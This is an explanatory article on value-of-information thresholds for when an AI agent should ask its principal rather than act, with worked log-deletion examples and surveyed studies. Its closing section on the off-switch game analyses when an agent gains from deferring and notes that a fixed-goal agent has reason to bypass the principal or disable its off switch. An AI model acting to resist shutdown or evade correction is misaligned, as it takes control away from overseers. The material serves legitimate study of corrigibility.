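# When an AI agent should ask instead of act: the value of information as a threshold

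## What is the value of information?

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by learning something before choosing than by choosing straight away. Ronald Howard set out the theory in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*, and analysts have since used it to judge whether a market survey or a clinical trial is worth paying for. The same calculation applies to an AI agent deciding whether to ask a question. An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as editing files or sending messages. The person or organisation it acts for is its *principal*, usually its user or developer. Principals often give incomplete instructions, and the agent can then act on its best guess or ask what the principal meant.

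Suppose a principal tells an agent to "clear out the old log files" on a company's machines. The company replaced one of its servers in the spring, so the principal might mean every log more than thirty days old, on any machine, or only the logs from the old server. If the agent deletes by age and the principal meant the server, it destroys records that someone may need next week to trace a fault. If it deletes only the old server's logs and the principal meant age, most of the clutter stays and the principal has to give the instruction again. Asking would avoid both mistakes, but it interrupts the principal and stops the work until a reply comes.

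An agent has *goal uncertainty* when it does not know which of several possible goals the principal has. Its *prior* is the set of probabilities it assigns to those goals before it hears an answer, and its *posterior* is the set it assigns afterwards. *Utility* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the principal. The *expected utility* of an action is its average utility across the possible goals, weighted by their probabilities.

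In the log file example, the unit of utility is a minute of the principal's time. The right deletion saves ten minutes of tidying. Deleting by age when the principal meant the server loses an hour, because someone has to restore the missing records from a backup. Deleting only the old server's logs does no harm under either reading, but it gains nothing if the principal meant age. The agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the principal meant age.

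| Action | Principal meant age (90%) | Principal meant the old server (10%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every log over thirty days old | +10 | −60 | 3 |
| Delete only the old server's logs | 0 | +10 | 1 |

Without an answer, the agent's best option is to delete by age, which saves an expected three minutes. With a reliable answer, it would make the correct deletion and save ten minutes, whichever reading was right. The answer is worth the difference, seven minutes, more than twice the expected benefit of acting on the guess, even though the guess is very probably correct.

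The general formula has the same shape. Write p for the agent's probabilities over goals g, and u(a, g) for the utility of action a when the goal is g. The best the agent can do with those probabilities is

V(p) = the maximum, over actions a, of Σ p(g) u(a, g), summed over goals g.

If the agent hears answer x, its probabilities change to pₓ and its best achievable expected utility changes to V(pₓ). The value of information is the average of that quantity over the possible answers, minus the best expected utility now:

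Value of information = Σ P(x) V(pₓ) − V(p), summed over answers x.

*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) defines the value of a signal the same way, with a "null signal" representing a decision made on the prior alone.

### Howard's bidding problem

Howard objected to attempts to apply Claude Shannon's theory of information, which came from communications engineering, to decisions. Shannon's measure, counted in bits, depends only on probabilities. The less likely a message was, the more information it carries. Howard pointed out that, by this measure, losing all one's money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper would carry the same amount of information if they were equally probable. Because the measure leaves out consequences, a decision-maker cannot use it to work out which uncertainty is worth removing. The modern version of Shannon's measure is *expected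 information gain*, the expected reduction in uncertainty from an answer, whatever its effect on the decision.

Howard's worked example is a contractor bidding for a job that will go to the lowest sealed bid. The contractor doesn't know what the job will cost or what rivals will bid. A higher bid earns more if it wins but is less likely to win. Howard asked how much the contractor should pay an imaginary clairvoyant to reveal either the cost or the rivals' bids.

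Suppose the cost of the job is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $1 million, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $2 million, independently of the cost. The average cost is then $500,000. The contractor's best bid is $1.25 million, which has a three in eight chance of winning and earns $750,000 on average if it wins, so the expected profit is $281,250.

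If the clairvoyant reveals the cost, the best bid becomes $1 million plus half the cost. This raises the expected profit to about $291,700, so knowing the cost is worth only about $10,400. A contractor who instead knows the rival bid can bid just below it whenever it exceeds $500,000, and stay out otherwise. Expected profit doubles to $562,500, so knowing the rival bid is worth $281,250, or 27 times as much as knowing the cost. Yet the two contain nearly the same amount of information in Shannon's sense, since stating the cost to the nearest thousand dollars takes about 10 bits and stating the rival bid takes about 11.

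Knowing both numbers is worth about $302,100, roughly $10,400 more than the sum of their separate values. Howard pointed out this effect, which arises even when the two unknowns are independent. The contractor who knows both numbers never takes a job at a loss or passes up a profitable one, but knowing only one does not guarantee this. Chen and Waggoner call such pieces of information complements. In their example, a commuter is deciding whether to take an umbrella, and temperature and dew point are of little use separately for predicting rain but help a good deal together. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes, since each is probably worth less to someone who already has the other. An agent with two questions about a task therefore cannot always value them separately.

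### Perfect and imperfect information

Howard's clairvoyant supplies *perfect information*, an answer that removes all uncertainty about the question. Most answers leave some uncertainty. Rice's doctoral thesis, *The Economics of Decision Making* (1974), places real data between useless data, which leave the decision-maker's prior unchanged, and perfect data, which amount to clairvoyance.

Suppose the principal is away and the agent can only ask a colleague, who is right about the principal's meaning 80% of the time. With probability 0.74 the colleague answers "by age", and the agent's confidence in that reading rises from 90% to about 97%. With probability 0.26 the colleague answers "the old server", and the agent's confidence in the age reading falls to about 69%. Deleting by age is then too dangerous, even though that reading is still the more likely one, so the agent does better to delete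 only the old server's logs. Averaged over both replies, the agent can expect to save 6.8 minutes by asking, rather than the 3 it would save without asking. The colleague's answer is therefore worth 3.8 minutes, compared with 7 for the principal's.

Imperfect information is never worth more than perfect information about the same unknown, so the value of perfect information is an upper limit on the value of any question about that unknown. This limit may be far above the question's actual value. Ponssard (1974), in *A Note on Information Value Theory for Experiments Defined in Extensive Form*, cites a textbook case in which an experiment is worth 25.25 and perfect information 70. An agent can therefore reject a question if even a perfect answer would not justify asking, but a high limit does not show that the question is worth asking.

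### Why free information does no harm on average

A decision-maker who maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes's theorem never expects to lose by taking free information. To see why, let q be the probability that the principal meant age. Deleting by age has expected utility 70q − 60, and deleting only the old server's logs has expected utility 10 − 10q. Plotted against q, these are straight lines that cross at q = 0.875. An agent that picks the better action gets the higher of the two lines at each q, so its expected utility falls until q = 0.875 and then rises. This curve is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it never passes below it. More actions add more lines, and with more goals the lines become planes, but, as Ponssard notes, the maximum of any set of them is still convex.

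Each possible answer to a question leads the agent to a posterior, and the average of these posteriors, weighted by how likely each answer is, equals the prior. For example, the colleague's two replies have probabilities 0.74 and 0.26 and lead to posteriors of 97% and 69%, which average to 90%. The expected utility of deciding after the answer therefore lies on a line or plane joining points of the curve, while the expected utility of deciding now lies on the curve. The value of information is the gap between the two, which cannot be negative because the curve is convex. For the principal's own answer, the line is flat at 10 and the curve is at 3 when q = 0.9, so the gap is the seven minutes found earlier.

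This can also be shown without geometry. An agent that has heard the answer can still do whatever it would have done without it. Doing so gives the same expected utility as before, and choosing the best action for each answer can only match or improve on that.

Philosophers usually credit the theorem to the statistician I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967. According to Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, Good pointed to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's 1961 textbook as a partial anticipation, Leonard Savage had proved a form of the result in 1954, and Frank Ramsey had sketched it on two unpublished manuscript pages in the 1920s. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published it in 1931, in a paper that later writers neglected, according to Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024).

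The guarantee holds only on average. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives a case in which a true piece of information makes someone worse off. The weather is equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying in is worth 8. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so the person stays in. If they learn that it is not raining, they go out, expecting 10, but if it is windy they get 6 instead of the 8 they would have had by staying in. Finding out whether it is raining is still the right policy, because it raises the expected result from 8 to about 9.3.

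### Answers that are worth nothing

The value of information is zero when no possible answer would change the action. In an example from Savage, which Pettigrew quotes, a businessman is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. He finds that he would buy whether the Democrat or the Republican won. He therefore has no reason to wait for the result, however uncertain it is.

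The same thing can happen with the log files. If the machines still in use are too new to have logs over thirty days old, both readings pick out the same files, and even a perfect answer about the principal's meaning is worth nothing. An answer can also change the agent's beliefs and still be worth nothing. If the agent asks a colleague who is right only 55% of the time, "by age" raises its confidence in that reading to about 92% and "the old server" lowers it to 88%. Both figures are above 87.5%, where the two lines cross, so the agent deletes by age whatever the colleague replies. The value of information is therefore zero, even though the expected information gain is positive.

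The value of an answer therefore depends on the decision it informs, and one answer may inform several decisions. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) covers the case in which a decision-maker faces a second, separate choice that depends on the same unknown. The utilities of the two choices add, and so do the values of the information for each. If the agent must also decide which logs to copy to the new backup system, and the meaning of "old" determines that too, the question is worth more than seven minutes.

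### What the proof assumes

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz considers Good's conclusion plainly false as a general claim, because it depends on the proof's presuppositions. According to Wheeler, Bayesians more usually hold that apparent exceptions just involve a hidden cost of learning. Either way, an agent designer needs to know what the proof assumes.

The agent must use a single prior both to weigh the possible goals and to predict the answers. The expected gain is the agent's own estimate, so it may not be real if the prior is badly wrong. The agent must also update correctly on the answer, choose the best action afterwards, and know in advance that it will do both. Skyrms's counterexample is a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then picks the worst available action.

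Pettigrew also requires that what the agent learns is true, and that in each possible situation exactly one of the possible pieces of evidence is true. An unreliable colleague does not break the first condition if the agent treats the evidence as "the colleague said age" and not as "the principal meant age".

The proof assumes that asking changes neither the available actions and their consequences nor the facts the question is about. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with a film scene in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. In the log files example, the assumption fails if the disk fills up while the agent waits for a reply. The proof also assumes that the choice of action does not affect which possibility is true. The log files example meets this condition, since deleting a file does not change what the principal meant an hour earlier.

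Finally, getting the answer must involve no loss, but asking a principal always involves some. The *query cost* is everything lost by asking, including the principal's time, the interruption and the delay, measured in the same units as utility. Howard's theory subtracts the query cost from the value of information, so the agent should ask only if the value of information exceeds the query cost. In the log-file case, it should ask if the query cost is less than seven minutes. The *asking threshold* is the probability or stake at which asking and acting are equally good.

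## At what probability does the rule say to ask?

When an instruction has only two readings, Howard's rule reduces to two probability thresholds. An agent should ask if its confidence in one of the readings falls between the thresholds and act if it falls outside them.

### Two readings and one question

Let p be the probability of reading 1 and 1 − p the probability of reading 2. If the agent acts on reading 1 and the principal meant reading 2, the principal loses A compared with the right action. If the agent acts on reading 2 and the principal meant reading 1, the loss is B. If the agent asks, it gets a perfect answer and the loss is c, in the same units.

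Acting on reading 1 without asking has an expected loss of (1 − p)A, and acting on reading 2 has an expected loss of pB. An agent that cannot ask should take the action with the smaller expected loss. A perfect answer would remove that loss, so the value of perfect information is the smaller of (1 − p)A and pB. The agent should ask when this exceeds c, which requires both of the following:

(1 − p)A > c, or p < 1 − c/A

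pB > c, or p > c/B

The agent should therefore ask when p is between c/B and 1 − c/A. Above that range it should act on reading 1, and below it on reading 2.

The answer is worth most when the two expected losses are equal. This happens at p = A/(A + B), where the answer is worth AB/(A + B). If the loss from asking is greater than that, the agent should never ask, however unsure it is. For example, if the two mistakes are equally bad, asking is never worthwhile when the loss from asking is more than half the loss from a mistake. AB/(A + B) is always less than the smaller of A and B, because the agent can always choose the action whose failure causes the smaller loss.

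In the log-file example, reading 1 is "delete by age". Wrongly deleting by age loses an hour instead of saving ten minutes, so A is 70. Wrongly deleting only the old server's logs misses a ten-minute saving, so B is 10. Suppose asking takes one minute of the principal's time. A depends on what happens to the deleted files. If the agent only moves them to a folder where the principal can restore them at once, a mistake wastes only the tidying, and A is 10. If there is no backup and someone has to spend three hours rebuilding the records, A is about 200.

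| Loss from wrongly deleting by age (A) | Ask when p is between | Expected loss of the best guess at p = 0.95 | At p = 0.95 | Most a question can be worth at any p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.5 minutes | Act | 5 minutes |
| 70 minutes | 0.10 and 0.986 | 3.5 minutes | Ask | 8.75 minutes |
| 200 minutes | 0.10 and 0.995 | 9.5 minutes | Ask | 9.5 minutes |

An agent that is 95% sure the principal meant age should go ahead if the files are easy to restore. If they are not, it should ask, because deleting by age without asking is justified only when p exceeds 0.995. The agent's confidence and the burden of asking are the same in both cases, so no single confidence threshold suits both tasks. As A grows, the upper limit approaches 1, so an agent facing a very large loss should ask even when it is almost certain.

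If the agent can't ask, a large A can also change which action is best. With A at 200 and p at 0.95, deleting by age has an expected loss of 10 minutes and deleting only the old server's logs has an expected loss of 9.5 minutes, so the agent should delete only the old server's logs, even though it considers that reading only 5% likely.

These limits assume a perfect answer, and a less reliable one narrows the range of probabilities at which the agent should ask. With more than two readings, there is no single p to compare with the limits, but the agent should still ask if the expected loss of the best available action exceeds c.

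### LookOut's two thresholds

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this reasoning to LookOut, an assistant that Microsoft Research built for Outlook. Whenever the user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule an appointment or look at the calendar. The classifier was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in a draft appointment.

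Horvitz began with the choice between acting and doing nothing. The user either wants the service or doesn't, and LookOut either provides it or doesn't, so he gave each of the four possible outcomes a utility between zero and one. As with the two log deletions, the expected utilities of acting and of doing nothing are straight lines when plotted against the probability that the user wants the service. The lines cross at a threshold probability, and LookOut should act above it and do nothing below it.

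Asking adds a third line to the graph. A question usually bothers an uninterested user less than an unwanted calendar window does, but an interested user would rather see the calendar straight away. The line for asking is therefore typically above the other two in the middle of the graph, which gives two thresholds instead of one. LookOut should do nothing below the lower threshold, ask between the two, and act above the upper one.

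For example, suppose the utility is 1 when LookOut helps a user who wants help or leaves alone a user who doesn't. It is 0 when LookOut opens an unwanted calendar window, 0.6 when it leaves a user who wants help to schedule by hand, and 0.9 when it asks, whether or not the user wants help. If LookOut can't ask, it should act when the probability that the user wants help is above 0.71. If it can ask, it should do nothing below 0.25, ask between 0.25 and 0.9, and act above 0.9. The limits 0.25 and 0.9 are c/B and 1 − c/A, with A = 1, B = 0.4 and c = 0.1.

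Doctors face the same choice between doing nothing, testing and treating. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that Pauker and Kassirer split the threshold for treating a disease into a testing threshold and a test-treatment threshold. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* gives an example in which the original single threshold is low. Malaria can kill a young child and the treatment is fairly cheap, so where the disease is common and no test is available, fever alone justifies treatment. Once a rapid test exists, the clinician should use it only if the result could change the treatment.

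Horvitz noted that the thresholds should change with the circumstances. An unwanted interruption does more harm to a user who is absorbed in another task, which raises the threshold for acting. A larger screen lowers it, because an unwanted window hides less of the user's work. A user in a hurry loses more when help doesn't come, which also lowers the threshold.

The penalty for asking a question can also depend on what the principal meant. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) derives thresholds for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. The penalty for executing an instruction without asking is 5 units if it is ambiguous and 20 if it is unsafe. The penalty for asking is 1 if the instruction is clear, 0 if it is ambiguous, because the robot needed to ask, and 2 if it is unsafe, because an insistent person may talk the robot into carrying it out. If the only doubt is whether an instruction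 is clear or ambiguous, the robot should execute it when the probability that it is clear exceeds 5/6, or about 83%. If the doubt is whether it is clear or unsafe, the threshold is 18/19, or about 95%. If every question carried a penalty of 1, the threshold for the ambiguous case would be 80%.

### What "ask below 95%" implies

LookOut also let users set the two thresholds without specifying utilities. Horvitz remarked that such thresholds "imply a deeper implicitly assumed expected-utility model". If an agent is right to act only when its confidence exceeds t, then t = 1 − c/A, so A/c = 1/(1 − t). An agent that asks below 95% confidence therefore behaves as if a wrong action were 20 times as bad as a question.

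A web page titled *The Secret Weapon for Better AI Responses: Ask Until You're 95% Sure* recommends adding a prompt that tells the chatbot to ask questions until it is 95% sure, and suggests 99% for critical tasks and 80% for brainstorming. The 99% threshold implies that a mistake is as bad as asking 100 questions, and the 80% threshold implies that it is as bad as asking 5. Raising the percentage with the stakes fits the rule, but the user has to judge the stakes of each request in advance.

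With the log files, a fixed 95% cut-off can make the agent ask needlessly or, worse, delete files when it should have asked. If the files are easy to restore and the agent is 92% sure that the principal meant age, it spends a minute asking to avoid an expected loss of 48 seconds. If there is no backup and the agent is 96% sure, it deletes by age with an expected loss of eight minutes, which a one-minute question would have prevented.

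A single cut-off is correct if all mistakes are equally harmful and all questions are equally burdensome. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives a more general condition: the benefit of acting must rise steadily with the probability that the user needs help, and the other features of the action must stay fixed or be averaged out correctly.

### Do derived thresholds beat a confidence cut-off?

In practice an agent has only estimates of the probabilities, so thresholds derived from costs can do worse than a simple cut-off. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon on a given day. A human expert can review the prediction at a cost of 1 unit. Missing a dangerously warm day costs 100 units and a false alarm costs 3; these figures are illustrative. If the reviewer is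 always right, no single threshold on the chance of error works for both kinds of prediction, because a prediction that the day is safe needs review when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1/100, while a prediction of danger needs review only when that chance exceeds 1/3.

Even so, the simpler method did better on new data from the same river. Chow's rule, which sends low-confidence predictions for review, had an average loss of 0.416 units a day, compared with 0.567 for a policy that combined the two thresholds with a learned estimate of error. The learned estimate was slightly better at ranking predictions by their risk of error. But the policy needed accurate probabilities near 1%, and there were only 1,195 days of data to learn them from, with errors on about 8% of those days. The policy sent 44% of days for review, compared with 31% under Chow's rule.

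The derived thresholds depend on *calibration*, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predictions turn out to be true. Derner's robot experiments show how much this matters. Three small language models, each with and without a short reasoning step, classified instructions as clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. One probability estimate came from asking the model the same question ten times and counting the answers. Another combined those counts with the model's scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. Derner fitted both estimates on household instructions, then tested them on other household instructions, on two new robot settings (an assembly cell and an indoor delivery robot), and on TRUST-NAV, other authors' set of smart-home instructions. The figures below are average losses per instruction.

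| Method | Household | New robot settings | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted confidence cut-off, vote only | 0.367 | 0.077 | 0.117 |
| Thresholds derived from costs, vote only | 0.372 | 0.117 | 0.242 |
| Thresholds derived from costs, vote and scores | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |

With the vote alone, the derived thresholds did no better than the fitted cut-off on household instructions and worse elsewhere. The ten answers were often unanimous, so the probability estimate took few distinct values. For two of the six model configurations, even ten votes for "clear" left the calibrated probability below the threshold for execution, so the robot asked about every clear instruction. The better probability estimate fixed this, but outside the household setting its results did not differ significantly from those of the cut-off.

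The derived thresholds still have one practical advantage. An operator can change the penalties for asking and for mistakes without refitting anything, whereas a fitted cut-off would need new tuning. If the penalty for each question doubles, for example, the threshold for executing a possibly ambiguous instruction falls from 5/6 to 5/7. The benefit of deriving the threshold should also grow as the stakes vary more from task to task. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a value-of-information agent scored 14.14 on a mix of guessing games in which a correct answer was worth either 1 or 10, against 11.49 for the best-tuned confidence cut-off.

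### Entropy and expected information gain

Some agents ask when their probabilities have high *entropy*, Shannon's measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Like a confidence cut-off, an entropy cut-off ignores how bad a mistake would be. If the two readings of the log-file instruction have probabilities of 95% and 5%, the entropy is 0.29 bits whether a mistake would waste ten minutes or 200.

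Expected information gain, measured as the fall in entropy, can also rank the wrong question first. Suppose the agent considers asking whether the principal wants the logs cleared to free disk space or to make the remaining logs easier to search. It thinks the two motives are equally likely, so the answer would provide one bit of information. But if the motive is unrelated to which logs the principal meant, the agent will delete the same files either way, and the answer is worth nothing. Asking "by age, or only the old server?" provides only 0.29 bits, but is worth 9.5 minutes if there is no backup. An agent that ranks questions by information gain would ask about the motive first.

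Tuisov (2026) proved in *Search as Computation Allocation* that there is no limit to how badly such a ranking can do. The proof concerns search algorithms that choose which calculation to run next, but the argument applies equally to questions. An agent might face two independent unknowns. One is a fair coin flip, and a wrong guess about it does very little harm. The other has a 5% chance of differing from what the agent expects, but a wrong guess about it does 1,000 times as much harm. The coin flip carries more information, yet learning the other fact is worth 100 times as much. If the other harm stays the same, this ratio grows without limit as the harm from a wrong guess about the coin flip shrinks toward zero.

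The two measures coincide when the final task is to state probabilities and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth. Tuisov also showed that an answer carrying very little information can't be worth much if losses are bounded. Its value is at most the largest possible loss times the square root of half the information gain, measured in natural units (one bit is about 0.69 of them). For the log files, with 0.29 bits and a largest loss of 200 minutes, this limit is about 63 minutes, well above the answer's actual value of 9.5 minutes.

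Information gain is nonetheless a common criterion. *CLAIM* (2026) describes a method for choosing among clarifying questions. A *simulated user*, a language model that plays the person who made the request, answers each candidate question. Several models then answer the original request again, and the method selects the question that most reduces the entropy of their answers. This is a reasonable shortcut if all wrong answers are about equally bad. Deciding whether to ask at all is harder. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that asks only when the largest expected information gain exceeds the burden of the interaction. That comparison requires converting bits into the principal's time, and no fixed rate works for every case. When an agent is 95% confident about which logs the principal meant, each bit of information on that question is worth less than two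 minutes if the files are easy to restore and about 33 minutes if there is no backup.

### How people decide whether to ask

People seem to weigh both how uncertain they are and how bad a mistake would be, at least roughly. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) tested this in two experiments and modelled the results with *expected regret*. The regret of an action is how much worse it turns out than the best action for the principal's actual goal, and expected regret averages this over the possible goals. The expected regret of the best action available without asking is the value of perfect information, since a perfect answer would let the decision-maker choose the best action for every goal. In the log-file example, the expected regret of deleting by age is (1 − p)A.

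In the first experiment, 125 people chose replies to questions such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?" They could list everything, list only one of two categories (soft drinks, say), or ask what the customer wanted. The researchers varied the length of the full list (two or four items per category) and whether customers were equally likely to want either category or almost certain to want a particular one.

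With a long list, participants' odds of asking were nearly five times as high when the customer's preference was uncertain. With a short list, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often participants asked, and they dealt with it by listing everything.

This follows from how the model scores replies. A partial list scores 1 if it covers what the customer wants and 0 otherwise, while a full list scores 1 minus the effort of reciting it. The expected regret of the best reply is therefore the smaller of two numbers, the chance that a partial list is wrong and the effort of the full list. The fitted effort is 0.32 for a long list and 0.11 for a short one, and the fitted chance of error is 0.49 under high uncertainty and 0.17 under low. As uncertainty increases, expected regret rises from 0.17 to 0.32 for a long list but stays at 0.11 for a short one, because the effort of reciting a short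 list is below the chance of error at both levels of uncertainty.

In Tsvilodub and colleagues' model, the probability of asking rises smoothly with expected regret instead of jumping at a sharp threshold, and it passes one half at a regret of 0.18. At the average fitted values, the rise is gradual. A regret of 0.11 gives about a 44% chance of asking, and 0.32 gives about 62%. People's real threshold may be sharper, because the researchers capped the steepness in advance and its plausible range extends up to the cap. The model reproduced how often people asked, and it predicted the data better than versions that left out cost or uncertainty. It did not fit the full pattern of replies, partly because participants tended to pick whichever category the story had mentioned last.

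The second experiment used instructions, which are closer to what an agent receives. The researchers asked 120 people to imagine, for example, a friend saying "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Participants rated how likely they were to take each of several actions, from 0 to 100. A mistake was trivial in some scenarios, such as opening the wrong cabinet, and serious in others, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

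Going from one possible meaning to two raised the rating for asking by about 20 points, but going from two to three made no difference. A threshold would produce this pattern if two possible meanings were already enough to justify a question. The effect of the stakes is harder to reconcile with the rule, because more serious mistakes raised the rating by only about 4.5 points, although a broken door is far worse than a glance into the wrong cabinet. Tsvilodub and colleagues did not fit their model to these scenarios because they saw no obvious common unit for wasted time and irreversible damage. Neither experiment varied how burdensome it was to ask, so the results don't show whether people ask less when asking is more burdensome.

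## Why would an agent that is unsure of its goal let a human decide?

An agent that asks a question still chooses the action itself after getting the answer. It can also *defer*, which means proposing an action and letting the principal decide whether it happens. An agent with a fixed goal has little reason to defer, because a principal who refuses the action or switches the agent off stops it from reaching that goal. Computer scientist Stuart Russell summed this up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) showed that an agent has a reason to defer if it is uncertain what its principal wants, because the principal's decision gives it information.

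### The off-switch game

The off-switch game is an *assistance game*, in which a person and an AI agent receive the same payoff but only the person knows what the payoff depends on. The agent has to learn this by watching the person and interacting with them, so an instruction, a correction or an attempt to switch the agent off is evidence about what it should be doing. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) explains that researchers originally called these games cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. Inverse reinforcement learning infers goals from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that achieves a given goal.

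In the off-switch game, the agent is considering a single action. The action has utility U for the principal, which may be positive or negative, and the agent has only a probability distribution over U. The game has two steps:

1. The agent acts at once, switches itself off, or proposes the action and waits. Acting yields U and switching off yields 0.
2. If the agent waits, the principal, who knows U, either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

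Acting at once includes anything that bypasses the principal, such as disabling the off switch.

A rational principal lets the action go ahead only if U is positive. By waiting, the agent therefore gets U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. If it doesn't wait, the best it can expect is the larger of the average of U and 0. The incentive to wait, Δ, is the difference:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

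Here E[ ] means the average over the agent's probabilities. Δ is the value of information for one yes-or-no question, "Is this action better than doing nothing?" Like the value of any free information, it cannot be negative. It is positive whenever the agent thinks the action might help and might also do harm, even if harm is very unlikely. Learning the exact value of U would be worth no more than the yes-or-no answer, because the agent is choosing between only two outcomes.

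In the log-file example, an agent that immediately deletes logs by age expects to gain three minutes. An agent that proposes the deletion and waits expects to gain nine, because the principal blocks the deletion in the one case in ten where it would lose an hour. The difference, Δ, is six minutes. Asking which logs the principal meant is worth seven minutes. In the off-switch game, the agent is off after a "no", but an agent that has learned that the principal meant the old server can delete those logs instead. This gains ten minutes in one case out of ten, which adds one minute on average.

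### How much uncertainty makes waiting worthwhile

Suppose the agent's probabilities for U follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the principal never makes a mistake, the incentive to wait is

Δ = σφ(|μ|/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. Δ grows as σ increases and shrinks as μ moves away from zero in either direction. The table compares two agents that both expect the action to be worth 1.

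| Agent's belief about U | Chance that the action is harmful | Δ | Δ minus a query cost of 0.05 | Best choice with that query cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 1, standard deviation 2 | 31% | 0.40 | 0.35 | Wait |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 | −0.046 | Act |

The original game has no query cost, so both agents should wait. With a query cost of 0.05, the second agent should act without asking. For a mean of 1, asking is worth that cost only when the standard deviation is above about 0.85, the point at which the chance of harm is about 12%.

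Freedman and Gleave argue that the burden of queries matters in practice because an assistant makes so many small decisions. They imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut off each time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a cushion. The robot would probably never do anything unwanted, but would need so much attention that it would be nearly useless.

The burden of asking a person can justify acting without permission, but it does not justify disabling the off switch. In the original game, these are the same move. An agent that takes a routine action but leaves the switch working avoids interrupting the principal, who can still stop it. Freedman and Gleave point out that such an agent still values feedback and shuts off when told to. They are unsure whether to call it *corrigible*, the usual term for an agent that lets people correct it or switch it off.

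### When the principal makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is almost certain that it should drive there safely. A toddler who presses a big red off switch has probably not noticed a fault, so the car should not give the toddler one.

To model mistakes, they assumed that the principal approves an action with probability

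π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β))

The principal makes few mistakes when much is at stake and more when U is close to zero. The number β sets how error-prone the principal is. As β approaches zero the mistakes disappear, and as it becomes very large the principal's choice approaches a coin flip. For a normal distribution of U, the incentive to wait becomes

Δ = σ²E[dπ/dU] − |μ|Pr(correction)

The derivative dπ/dU is how fast the chance of approval rises as the action gets better. Its average is high when the principal's approval depends closely on how good the action is. Multiplying this average by σ², the agent's uncertainty, gives the benefit of consulting someone who knows more. A correction is a decision that overrules the agent's best guess by stopping an action it would have taken or approving one it would have dropped. The second term is the loss the agent would expect if corrections came at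 random, regardless of how good the action is.

With β = 1, the principal makes the wrong decision 27% of the time when an action is worth 1 or −1. For the agent with a standard deviation of 2, the two terms are 0.56 and 0.35, so Δ falls from 0.40 to 0.21 and the agent should still wait. For the agent with a standard deviation of 0.5, the terms are 0.05 and 0.28, so Δ is −0.23 and the agent should act at once, even if asking has no other drawback.

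Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) showed in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that an agent should wait exactly when |μ| is at most σ²/(2β). The more uncertain agent in the table should defer until β reaches 2, when the principal misjudges an action worth 1 about 38% of the time. The more confident agent should stop deferring once β exceeds 0.125, even though a principal at that threshold misjudges such an action only about once in 3,000 times.

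Normal distributions leave out many cases, including the log files, where only two outcomes are possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the calculation to any distribution of U and any pattern of mistakes. An agent that would otherwise act should defer if it expects correct refusals to prevent more harm than the benefit lost to mistaken ones. For the log files, correct refusals can prevent an expected loss of up to six minutes, and mistaken refusals can lose an expected gain of up to nine. If the principal is as likely to refuse a good action as to allow a bad one, the agent should defer as long as that error rate is below 40%.

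These results are for a single agent. Agrawal and colleagues also studied two agents that would each defer if the other were off. If the utilities of their actions add together, both still defer when they operate at the same time. If one agent's choice can change the value of the other's action, the agents may stop deferring.

### Why more uncertainty is not always better

Uncertainty increases an agent's incentive to wait, but a designer can make an agent too uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated an agent that received a noisy estimate of a customer's preferences, and varied how uncertain the agent remained afterward. The average payoff was highest when the agent was as uncertain as Bayes's theorem prescribed. Extra uncertainty made the agent more willing to wait but lowered the payoff.

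The loss was greater when the agent had more actions to choose from. An agent that knows nothing about the principal's preferences cannot tell which action to propose, so it may use its one proposal on something useless. An agent that exaggerates its uncertainty also defers to the wrong people. In the example above, an agent with a true standard deviation of 0.5 that behaved as if it were 2 would wait for the error-prone principal and lose an average of 0.23 each time.

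Too little uncertainty is also dangerous, and an agent's learning method can cause it. In the version of the game in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the principal first sends the agent a set of choices, which might show, for example, which of two amounts of butter the principal prefers in a risotto. The agent estimates the principal's utility function from these choices, then makes a new recipe, keeps the old one, or proposes the new one and lets the principal decide.

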